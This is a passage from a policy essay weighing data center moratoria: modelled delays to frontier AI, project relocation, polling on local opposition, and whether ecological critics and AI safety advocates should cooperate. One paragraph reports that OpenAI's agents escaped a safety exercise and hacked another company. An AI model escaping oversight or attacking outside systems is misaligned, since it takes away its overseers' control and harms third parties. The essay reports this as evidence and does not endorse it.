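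The objection about existing data centers still stands because the bill does not limit the size of training runs on machines companies already have. The threat of repeal also remains. Even after the Democrats' gains in November, a bill would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to become law.

Some supporters within the safety movement defend the moratorium by arguing that if every country adopted one, the race to build more powerful AI would slow considerably. This is a good reason to treat an American law as an opening offer to other governments, but it does not show what the law would achieve if they refused.

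### Narayanan's estimate for a single state

According to Masley, who defends data centers and also worries about advanced AI, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has estimated that a state that bans data centers for a year probably delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that nobody builds the blocked centers elsewhere, which Masley considers unrealistic, so the true delay would be shorter. Masley does not give the rest of the calculation.

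A simple model shows what the estimate implies. Suppose that AI progress depends only on compute, that compute doubles every *T* months, and that a ban removes a share *f* of what developers would otherwise have had. They then reach any given level of compute later by

*T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*))

The table uses a doubling time of six months, the slower end of O'Neill and colleagues' range for frontier models.

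| Share of compute that the ban removes | Delay |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 hours |
| 1% | 2.6 days |
| 10% | 4 weeks |
| 50% | 6 months |

In this model, a delay of 5 to 10 hours implies that the ban removes about 0.1% of AI compute. AI-focused data centers used at most 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 18 gigawatts, so 0.1% is 18 megawatts, less than a single site at the federal bill's threshold. The estimate would therefore be reasonable for a state that was going to add very little capacity. A ban in a state that would have added 500 megawatts, or nearly 3% of the total, would delay progress by about a week if none of that capacity moved elsewhere.

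The delay could be longer still for Texas: if the state would have supplied 10% of the world's AI compute, losing all of it would cause a delay of about four weeks. Narayanan's figure should therefore not be applied to every state, but a delay of days or weeks would still give researchers and lawmakers little time. The model also leaves out improvements in algorithms, which would shorten the delay by letting developers do more with their remaining compute.

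Timing also limits the effect of state bans. New York's order stops permits, and a large data center usually takes more than a year to build after permitting, so a project blocked in 2026 might not have opened until 2028. If the AI Futures Project's forecasters are right that AI will probably be able to replace a company's research staff in 2027, the blocked New York centers would have opened too late to contribute. State bans would matter more if progress is slower than the forecasters expect.

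### Where blocked projects go

Developers have strong reasons to move when a state stops them. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), concludes that getting power quickly matters more than cheap energy or low taxes. It estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt center more than $500 million, which is more than 5% of the center's total value. If a developer could open in another state after a six-month delay instead, moving would save roughly half of this loss, minus the cost of new land and planning.

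Masley believes large AI companies usually go elsewhere instead of fighting local opposition, because training centers mainly need power and empty land, and America has plenty of both. Companies sometimes fight, as the developer in Saline Township did when it sued. Either response helps explain why local victories have not stopped total capacity from growing.

Relocating projects is becoming harder, however. AllMind reports that opposition blocked or stalled about $160 billion of projects in 2025 and that demand was shifting to Texas, Indiana and Ohio. Texas has since frozen grid approvals, and campaigners in Indiana have stopped at least a dozen proposed centers. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Texas's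 freeze undermined, at least for a few months, an assumption in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, from the economics blog Noahpinion. The post had regarded bans in Democratic states as almost harmless because the projects would go to Republican ones.

Some blocked projects would not have gone ahead anyway. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reports that power shortages and other constraints are delaying more projects than moratoria are. Money may also run short. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite a Gartner forecast that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue through 2030. They attribute the autumn drop in AI shares more to weak revenue than to the midterm elections.

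Lists of blocked projects are a poor measure of what moratoria achieve. If a state bans a data center that had no power connection and no financing, the ban delays nothing. A researcher would need to compare similar projects in places with and without moratoria, then check how much computing each developer had added across all its sites two or three years later.

### Training centers and centers that serve users

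Masley argues that communities are blocking the wrong data centers if the goal is to slow dangerous AI. Frontier training takes place on perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local block that has affected one. These campuses are usually far from large numbers of angry neighbors, with the exception of xAI's Colossus in Memphis. He expects restrictions to fall mainly on centers that run finished models, making AI slower and more expensive for the public while companies go on training more dangerous systems. He presents this as his impression rather than a measured result.

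The distinction between the two kinds of center is less firm than Masley suggests, because a company can often move work between them. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64% of its compute to improve its models and 19% to serve customers. If customer demand grew by half and the company could not open a new center, serving everyone would take another 9.5% of its compute. Taking all of that from model improvement would cut the compute for that work by about 15%. The company could instead raise prices or turn customers away, which is what Masley fears. Its choice would depend on whether it needed revenue more than a better model.

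Running models, known as inference, is also part of building better ones. Developers train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successful answers. They can also run AI agents that write code and conduct experiments. A center designed to serve customers could therefore run thousands of automated researchers, one of the uses that most worries safety advocates. Blocking it might slow the development of dangerous capabilities more than one would expect from counting only training campuses, but only if the company could not find the capacity elsewhere.

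Moratoria could also make AI harder to supervise. Masley points out that frontier models currently depend on a few very large campuses, which people can find by their size and heat. A size limit gives companies a reason to spread their computing across smaller buildings. New York's 50-megawatt threshold creates this incentive, while the federal bill largely avoids it by also covering any site that develops or runs AI at scale.

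### A national or international halt

Developers could not avoid a national halt by moving to another state. It would have a much larger effect than Narayanan estimates for a halt in one state, because the United States hosts roughly three quarters of the world's known AI supercomputing capacity, according to the research group Epoch AI.

If a federal law froze American compute for a year in which it would otherwise have doubled twice, companies would end the year with a quarter of the compute they had expected. If progress depended only on compute, the freeze would delay it by a year. If better algorithms accounted for half of progress, models would keep improving at half the usual speed, and the delay would be about six months. Companies could shorten the delay further by moving compute away from their customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, using the 19% of compute that serves customers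 to improve models instead would increase the compute for that work by 30%, which would make up for a little over two months of lost growth.

These figures fit the early critics' guess that a one-year halt would delay dangerous AI by months, but they are based on a law that stops upgrades. A halt to new buildings alone would let companies fill their existing ones with better chips. Chips they could not install might accumulate in warehouses. Companies could install them quickly when the halt ended, which would add to the sudden jump in capability that makes some safety advocates wary of pauses.

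Without export controls, American companies could also expand in Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with spare power. This would be worse for safety than no moratorium if the new sites were harder for American regulators to inspect. Masley thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy, and says this is the main way his skepticism could be wrong. The controls in the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill are strict enough to qualify. They would slow China for as long as it needed American technology. But Purser warns that such controls encourage other countries to make their own chips, and that concern would apply to American allies too.

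The comparison below applies the same rough assumptions to a halt of one year.

| Extent of the halt | Where builders could go | Likely delay to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| One town or county | The next county | Almost none |
| One state | Other states | Hours to days, or weeks for a very large state if nothing moved |
| United States, new buildings only | Other countries | Probably weeks to a few months |
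| United States, with bans on upgrades and chip exports | Mostly countries that can get Chinese chips | Several months for American companies, less for Chinese ones |
| All major AI powers | Secret sites | Several months for everyone |

Governments would be under less pressure to end an international halt early than a national one, because no rival would gain from it. An international halt would not necessarily last longer or slow American companies more than a strict national one. Inspectors could verify a ban on construction more easily than most other limits on AI because large sites are hard to hide, though a government could scatter some of its computing among ordinary buildings.

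Even if data center construction were banned worldwide, developers could still train new models in existing data centers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty addresses this by restricting training runs and gathering chips into monitored sites. The AI safety researcher David Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, likewise argues that people who want to stop AI need to target the chips. Developers could not evade a limit on chip production by moving a project to another country, because so few factories make the chips. But such a limit would do less than a construction ban for a town whose water or electricity is already under strain, because companies could still install the chips they had there.

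## Where ecological critics and AI safety advocates agree and differ

Ecological critics and safety advocates can support the same moratorium and still disagree about whether it worked. How long they can work together depends on what else they agree on.

### Common ground

Both movements distrust the race between AI companies, and so does much of the public. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters consider Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% say the opposite. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%. Teirstein and Yoder's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* cites a survey in which only 7% of voters trusted technology executives to make decisions that affect their lives.

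Ecological critics and AI safety advocates both reject the idea that AI development is inevitable. They believe that societies can decide not to build something, as many countries have done by banning human cloning. They differ in their objections to effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement which holds that fast, unrestricted technological development will solve the world's problems. O'Neill and colleagues, who contrast it with post-growth, object mainly to its faith in markets, while safety advocates object mainly to the speed of development it calls for.

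Ecological critics and AI safety advocates also agree that companies should disclose more, the public should have a say, and governments should limit computing, but they mean different things by each. More than 100 organizations signed Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, which demands that AI stay within planetary boundaries. Checking this requires figures on energy, water and materials, whereas safety advocates want to know how large a training run is and what the finished model can do. For ecological critics, public consent usually means that a community can refuse a data center. The 2025 statement on superintelligence asked for strong public support for building such a system at all, which would take more than one community's consent.

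Limits on computing differ in the same way. A cap on a company's total energy use would still let it use all of its processors to train one dangerous model. A cap on the size of any single training run would prevent that but allow any number of smaller runs, which together could use just as much electricity.

Disclosure is the easiest of these to combine. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, found that 74% of registered voters would require large data centers to disclose their electricity use. If data centers also reported their number of processors and largest training run, the disclosures would serve both movements at little extra cost.

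### Five test cases

The table gives each movement's likely verdict on five hypothetical cases, inferred from what its members have published. Some people in each movement would disagree with its verdict.

| Case | Ecological critics | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a frontier model entirely on clean power | Better, but most would still object | As dangerous as with any other power |
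| A public project sets out to build superintelligence | Divided | Opposed, unless it ended the race and put safety first |
| People widely use small, narrow models | Acceptable for useful purposes, within a resource cap | Mostly acceptable |
| AI becomes much more capable without new data centers | Less environmental harm, but the same concern about who controls it | Alarming |
| Researchers show that AI is safe, and it brings rapid growth | Opposed in rich countries without a resource cap | Mostly welcome |

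Clean power would remove most of the carbon emissions from training a model but not the mines, the land use or the concentration of wealth. Hogan and Lepage-Richer write that AI's extractivism is "not an accounting problem", so lower emissions alone would not satisfy them. O'Neill and colleagues might accept the model if it fitted within a cap and served a social need. Safety advocates worry about what the model might do, which does not depend on the source of its electricity. In their view, clean power could even increase the risk if it let a company start training sooner.

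A public superintelligence project would divide the ecological critics. Li favors public control within ecological limits, as do O'Neill and colleagues, while McQuillan thinks AI suits centralized power no matter who owns it. Most safety advocates would point out that changing the owner does not solve the alignment problem, though some would still prefer a single project to a race. O'Neill and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who compares leaving superintelligence to a startup with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

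Small, narrow models come closest to pleasing everyone. They fit Bhardwaj and colleagues' frugal AI and the "tool AI" that O'Neill and colleagues prefer, and a ban on superintelligence would leave them alone. Each side would want exceptions. A narrow model that designed viruses could be very dangerous, and huge numbers of small uses can add up. If 8 billion people each requested 100 short answers a day at 0.34 watt-hours, the total would be

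8 billion × 100 × 0.34 Wh × 365 days ≈ 99 TWh a year

or about a fifth of what all data centers used in 2025. Small models would probably need less energy per answer, but a degrowth scholar would still want a cap.

In the fourth case, danger can grow without an increase in resource use. Suppose a better algorithm lets a company get ten times as much useful work from the processors it already has. Its electricity use stays the same, at least until cheaper AI attracts more customers. A safety advocate would see a sudden jump in capability that no limit on data center construction could have prevented and nobody could detect from outside.

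The two movements' hopes differ in the last case. If safe AI raised growth in rich countries to 10% a year, their economies would double about every seven years. Many safety advocates would celebrate, but not all. Masley counts extreme concentration of power among the main risks of advanced AI, and an obedient system could make that worse. A degrowth scholar would ask how the economy could double so often without using far more energy and materials.

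### Whether AI is capable or mostly hype

Masley sees a large divide between people who think AI is dangerous because it is very capable and people who think it is dangerous because it is very stupid. Safety advocates and the companies they criticize are in the first group, while many ecological critics are in the second.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) give a recent version of the second view in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*. They argue that people use the word "AI" for chatbots, statistical methods and machines that do not exist, which makes ordinary software sound like a single agent with a will of its own. Executives' warnings of catastrophe then work as advertising, because a product that could destroy civilization must be extremely powerful. Protesters who repeat these warnings help the companies without meaning to. Luccioni and LaCroix describe demonstrations where some posters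 show killer robots and others give statistics on chatbots' water use.

Critics of the term "AI" are right that it causes confusion. For example, it leads people to blame AI for all the electricity that data centers use, when most of it goes to older services. But these critics go too far in concluding that policies to govern "AI" must fail. A law can regulate any model whose training took more than a stated number of calculations, as European law does, without defining intelligence.

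The theory that the industry's warnings about AI are marketing is harder to defend. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* calls it nonsense because telling customers that a product might kill them is terrible marketing. Warnings of mass unemployment have also given the industry's critics more arguments against it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Many of the people who worry don't sell AI. In a survey cited by O'Neill and colleagues, 38% of computer scientists gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction. Luccioni and LaCroix make a stronger point, that executives issue warnings while asking for capital, subsidized energy and weaker environmental rules. This is good evidence that the companies are opportunistic, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false.

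Events in 2026 count heavily against the view that AI is mostly hype. OpenAI's agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked another company. Masley writes that the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models, Fable and Mythos, because of what they could do in cyberattacks. Marketing does not explain that order, which kept customers from using the models. AI agents also rewrote a software package in seven programming languages in 15 days, and METR estimates that AI is responsible for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress.

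Luccioni and LaCroix argue that doing a task well does not prove a system has the general ability people associate with that task. This is true, but most of the danger depends on what a system does. A program that shuts down a hospital's computers causes the same harm whether or not it understands what a hospital is. Their argument is stronger against confident predictions of superintelligence, since success at hacking and programming does not guarantee success at everything else.

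The fall in AI shares is evidence about profits, not about what the models can do, because a capable technology can still be a bad investment. Railways changed the world, but many people who bought railway shares in the 1840s lost money.

Ecological critics would lose little by giving up the claim that AI is useless. If AI works well, more companies will buy it and more workers may lose their jobs, which strengthens much of the degrowth case. O'Neill and colleagues accept that AI is advancing very quickly and write that it could be a greater threat to humanity than climate change.

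### Longtermism and present harm

Many safety advocates have been influenced by longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks because far more people may live then than now. Hogan and Lepage-Richer argue that longtermism helps justify extraction. They see speculation about using technology to transcend human biology as a motive for building data centers and mines. They also argue that talk of artificial general intelligence and existential risk distracts governments from AI's present environmental damage, and so protects the mining and fossil fuel companies that supply the industry.

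The first charge fits people who want to build powerful AI quickly for the sake of a magnificent future, but not longtermists who want to slow down. Bostrom's reasoning implies that there is no hurry to build anything dangerous. In 2003 he calculated that, if the future could contain enough people, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

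But the same arithmetic gives ecological critics a legitimate worry. If trillions of future lives are at stake, a poisoned river in Congo counts for almost nothing unless it changes humanity's chances of survival. Many longtermists answer that people's rights limit what anyone may do for the future, but that limit comes from a separate moral principle, not from longtermism. Safety advocates can also make their case without longtermism, because a catastrophe in the next decade would kill people who are alive today.

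Ecological critics also care about the future, since much of the harm from carbon dioxide emitted now will fall on people born decades from now. The two movements differ more in the kind of evidence they have. Researchers can measure the nitrogen oxides from a gas turbine in Memphis, and climate scientists have a long record of temperatures. AI safety advocates have no past cases of superintelligent systems from which to estimate the chance of losing control of one.

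Each movement accuses the other of taking attention from the real problem. Hogan and Lepage-Richer think the focus on existential risk draws attention away from environmental harm. Masley fears that a politician who supports a data center moratorium will get credit for being tough on AI, and that voters will then see a law on frontier models as unnecessary. Recent events fit Masley's fear somewhat better, since New York and Texas restricted data centers while Congress passed no law on superintelligence. But this is weak evidence that one issue displaced the other, because governors can pause permits much more easily than Congress can pass a law.

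### Whether abundance is desirable

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence to bring "radical abundance", in which people no longer have to compete for scarce goods. Many safety advocates share the hope.

O'Neill and colleagues worry that if goods became very cheap and paid work disappeared, people might turn to consumption for meaning, and the extra resource use could eventually cause ecological collapse. They propose "collective self-limitation", in which communities decide democratically how much is enough. They also argue that abundance could make people unhappier, citing research in which the unlimited pursuit of pleasure leads to an inability to enjoy anything. That research falls far short of showing that cheap goods would make a whole society miserable.

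They write that "radical abundance for all" is more likely in a post-growth economy than under capitalism, which they expect to produce massive inequality. The disagreement is therefore partly about what there should be more of. For example, a vaccine uses few materials and could save millions of lives, while a second house for every family would take a lot of land and concrete.

Medicine offers the most room for agreement. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that medical research was the only one of 13 areas where Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, with 57% expecting a positive effect and 16% a negative one. A government could reserve computing for medicine during a slowdown without deciding how rich everyone should eventually become.

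### What would end a pause

Safety advocates would end a pause once they had good evidence that companies could control more capable systems, though some think gathering that evidence would take many years.

Many ecological critics do not want construction to resume after a moratorium. The AI Now Institute, in its announcement for a workshop on what should come next, describes the aim as lasting protection against the data center buildout. A degrowth government would replace the pause with a permanent cap on resource use. Residents who fight a single project may want much less, such as a quieter cooling system or a guarantee about their bills.

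These differences suggest how a coalition might break up. If researchers solved alignment, many safety advocates would leave and might campaign for more data centers. If companies paid all their own costs and stopped using drinking water, many residents would leave, but the safety advocates would still want a halt. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill is meant to prevent this by requiring laws on safety, jobs and the environment before construction can resume. In Asterisk, Purser complained that the result is a "progressive policy grab bag" that makes each problem less likely to get solved. A long list of requirements keeps every group in the coalition for longer, but it gives opponents more reasons to vote no.

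### Polls on why people oppose data centers

Most Americans oppose having a data center nearby, though the size of the majority depends on the question. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey, and the University of Virginia asked a nearly identical question in its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gives the latest result.

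| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | What people were judging | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Jones | March 2–18 | American adults | A data center "in your area" to support AI | 71% |
| University of Virginia | Published June 17 | About 3,200 adults | A new data center "in your local area" to support AI | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in their area | 61% |
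| Rasmussen Reports | November 15–17 | 1,045 likely voters | A data center in their community | 57% |

Polls that repeated their own questions found rising opposition to data centers. Annenberg's figure rose 12 points in about four months, and Rasmussen's rose from 52% in July to 57% in November. Heatmap found that more than 7 in 10 people opposed construction near their homes, up from just over 4 in 10 the previous fall. Opposition appears to fall across different polls because Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and 25% did.

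When pollsters ask opponents of data centers to explain their views in their own words, most cite the effects of the data centers themselves. Half of the opponents in an April Gallup survey mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution or noise. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned bills and other costs. The University of Virginia found that the words opponents used most were "water", "resources" and "environment".

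Opponents mentioned AI itself much less often. Masley points out that Gallup recorded negative views of AI among 14% of opponents and specific concerns about AI among 13%, but did not report how much the two groups overlapped. Between 14% and 27% of opponents therefore gave a reason connected with AI, and few of those reasons concerned catastrophe.

The percentages are higher when pollsters list possible concerns. In July, ARI's pollster asked 2,202 registered voters how concerned they were about each of six effects of building data centers. Higher electricity bills, deals made without public input and subsidies of unknown cost each worried 77%, while water worried 74% and noise 73%. These percentages are too close together to show much about which concern matters most. None of the six effects was about the dangers of AI. When the University of Virginia included AI development in a list of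 five factors, nearly 80% of opponents said all five had influenced them.

Public opinion of data centers' effects has also worsened. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares a Pew survey of 10,548 adults in July and August with one from January. The share who called data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%. The share who called them mostly bad rose from 38% to 50% for home energy costs and from 30% to 49% for the quality of life of people nearby.

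Masley concludes that people mostly mean what they say. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues instead that people distrust AI, technology companies and new construction, and then look for a reason to object. Some evidence supports this. Gallup found much less opposition to a local nuclear plant, at 53%, than to a data center. In a poll of 6,800 Americans reported in Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash* (2026), only 8% of opponents said they lived near a data center. Few opponents can therefore be describing their own experience, though they may sincerely believe what they have read about other towns.

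The Annenberg survey is the best evidence that dislike of AI is not the main cause of opposition to data centers. While that opposition rose by 12 points, the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed about the same, at 39%. Among heavy AI users, 60% opposed local data centers, compared with 64% of people who never used AI. Existing dislike of AI could still have contributed to the rise if more people had come to associate AI with data centers. Masley describes a poll in which an AI data center was less popular than an ordinary one, although both were unpopular. These results suggest that attitudes to AI add to the opposition but do not explain most of it.

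Many opponents would accept a data center on the right terms. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, calls this "conditional acceptance". The University of Virginia asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would accept only a rebate above $1 million. Even someone who feared superintelligence might take the $10,000, because a single local data center barely changes the global risk.

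### The case for an alliance

Some safety advocates want to join the opposition to data centers because it is popular and has already stopped projects. They would try to add AI safety clauses to local bans, such as one forbidding companies from releasing untested models in a county. The county might have no power to enforce this, but the dispute would make people ask what an untested model is. A ballot measure could raise the same question among millions of voters even if it failed.

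Others argue that politicians who do not believe AI will transform the world might still vote to limit large training runs because of their emissions. But these politicians would have no reason to keep the limit once companies trained their models on clean power.

PauseAI, a safety group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, adopts the ecological case in *Environmental impact of AI*. The page describes a "vicious cycle" in which companies use AI profits to build more factories and data centers, collect more data, automate more work and earn more profit. This is close to the degrowth account of capital accumulation, so the two movements have similar economic analyses as well as a shared target. The page also encourages supporters to talk with climate activists and organize joint protests at data centers.

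O'Neill and colleagues propose an alliance in which AI researchers learn from post-growth work on sufficiency and ownership, and post-growth scholars take AI's speed and existential risk seriously. They suggest using ecological models of the economy to study the effects of advanced AI, since most existing models cover jobs and leave out the environment. This cooperation is easier than a joint campaign because researchers can work together without agreeing on a policy.

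Another argument is that safety research needs to consider physical limits, such as the supply of energy and minerals. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of AI safety research priorities, leaves out both. Researchers usually assume that institutions, power grids and supply chains will keep working, but shortages could make AI harder to control. For example, expensive energy could cause a financial crisis in which an agency that inspects AI companies loses its staff while the government becomes desperate enough to hand important decisions to AI. Mining already takes more effort as the best ore runs out. In Chile's copper mines, energy use rose 46% between 2003 and 2013 while output rose 30%, so each tonne took about 12% more energy.

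How much this matters depends on when very capable AI arrives. If AI can replace a company's research staff in 2027, poorer copper ore will hardly have affected the institutions that have to control the technology. If that takes another 40 years, safety researchers would be unwise to assume that the world will stay as stable as it is now.

A reader who commented on Purser's essay defended the Sanders bill as a way to build a coalition. In the campaign for more housing in American cities, free-market libertarians and socialists, some of whom detest one another, can work together because each new apartment building gives all of them something they want. A data center moratorium is a less promising basis for a coalition because it might give residents what they want and safety advocates almost nothing.

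### The case against an alliance

Masley belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He thinks opposition to data centers is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he says he is not very confident. His main concern is that safety advocates could lose people's trust. They ask people to believe something that sounds like science fiction, so they need a reputation for accuracy. If they repeat a false claim, such as that every prompt uses a bottle of water, people who discover the error may dismiss their other claims. He also thinks such claims would attract recruits who care little about accuracy, in a field that depends on careful judgment.

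Masley knows of no safety group that spreads misleading statistics, but PauseAI's page comes close. It says that data centers emit "billions of tons of carbon dioxide". The IEA's forecast implies that they now emit about 175 million tonnes a year, less than a tenth of two billion. The page's figure for training is out of date and too low. It says that training one model can use more electricity than 100 American homes use in a year, but training Llama 3.1 405B would have used as much as about 4,000 homes do if it ran at peak power for 70 days.

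He also fears symbolic victories. He imagines two candidates, one who wants strict regulation of dangerous models and one who wants to ban data centers. Voters might see the second as tougher on AI companies, even if the ban only moved the data centers to another state.

A third worry is that environmental claims discourage people from trying AI and seeing how quickly it improves. Masley has met many people who avoided chatbots because they thought each prompt did serious damage. But using AI may not make people more worried about it. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. This does not refute Masley, because people who already like AI probably use it more, and the question was not about catastrophe. But it suggests that getting more people to use chatbots could make them less interested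 in slowing AI down.

*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, also by a writer who worries about existential risk, raises a different objection. It supports building more data centers in America so that companies do not put large numbers of chips in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia instead, which puts it at odds with most of the coalition.

Ecological critics who regard talk of existential risk as marketing would be equally reluctant, because they would not want to repeat it in their own campaigns. Money is another obstacle. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Food & Water Watch wants to stop companies like Anthropic from building, so its members might reasonably question whether a group with that donor would support them when it mattered.

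Partisanship could hurt both movements. Purser warns that a moratorium led by progressives could turn AI safety into a left-wing issue just when it needs support from both parties, though she allows that it might instead push Republicans to develop their own policies. Teirstein and Yoder describe how fracking became a partisan issue. At first, many New York Republicans had concerns about it. After the state banned it in 2014, the gas industry and Republican officials portrayed the opposition as an environmentalist plot against workers, and only five states now have bans.

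Data centers had not become a partisan issue by the summer of 2026. Annenberg found that 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed local construction. Teirstein and Yoder cite another survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans were opposed, compared with 44% of moderate ones. In June, Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported that Humans First, a conservative group, was organizing rallies in at least 13 places. Safety advocates could join these rallies with little risk of looking left-wing, but they might find few people there who wanted to discuss alignment.
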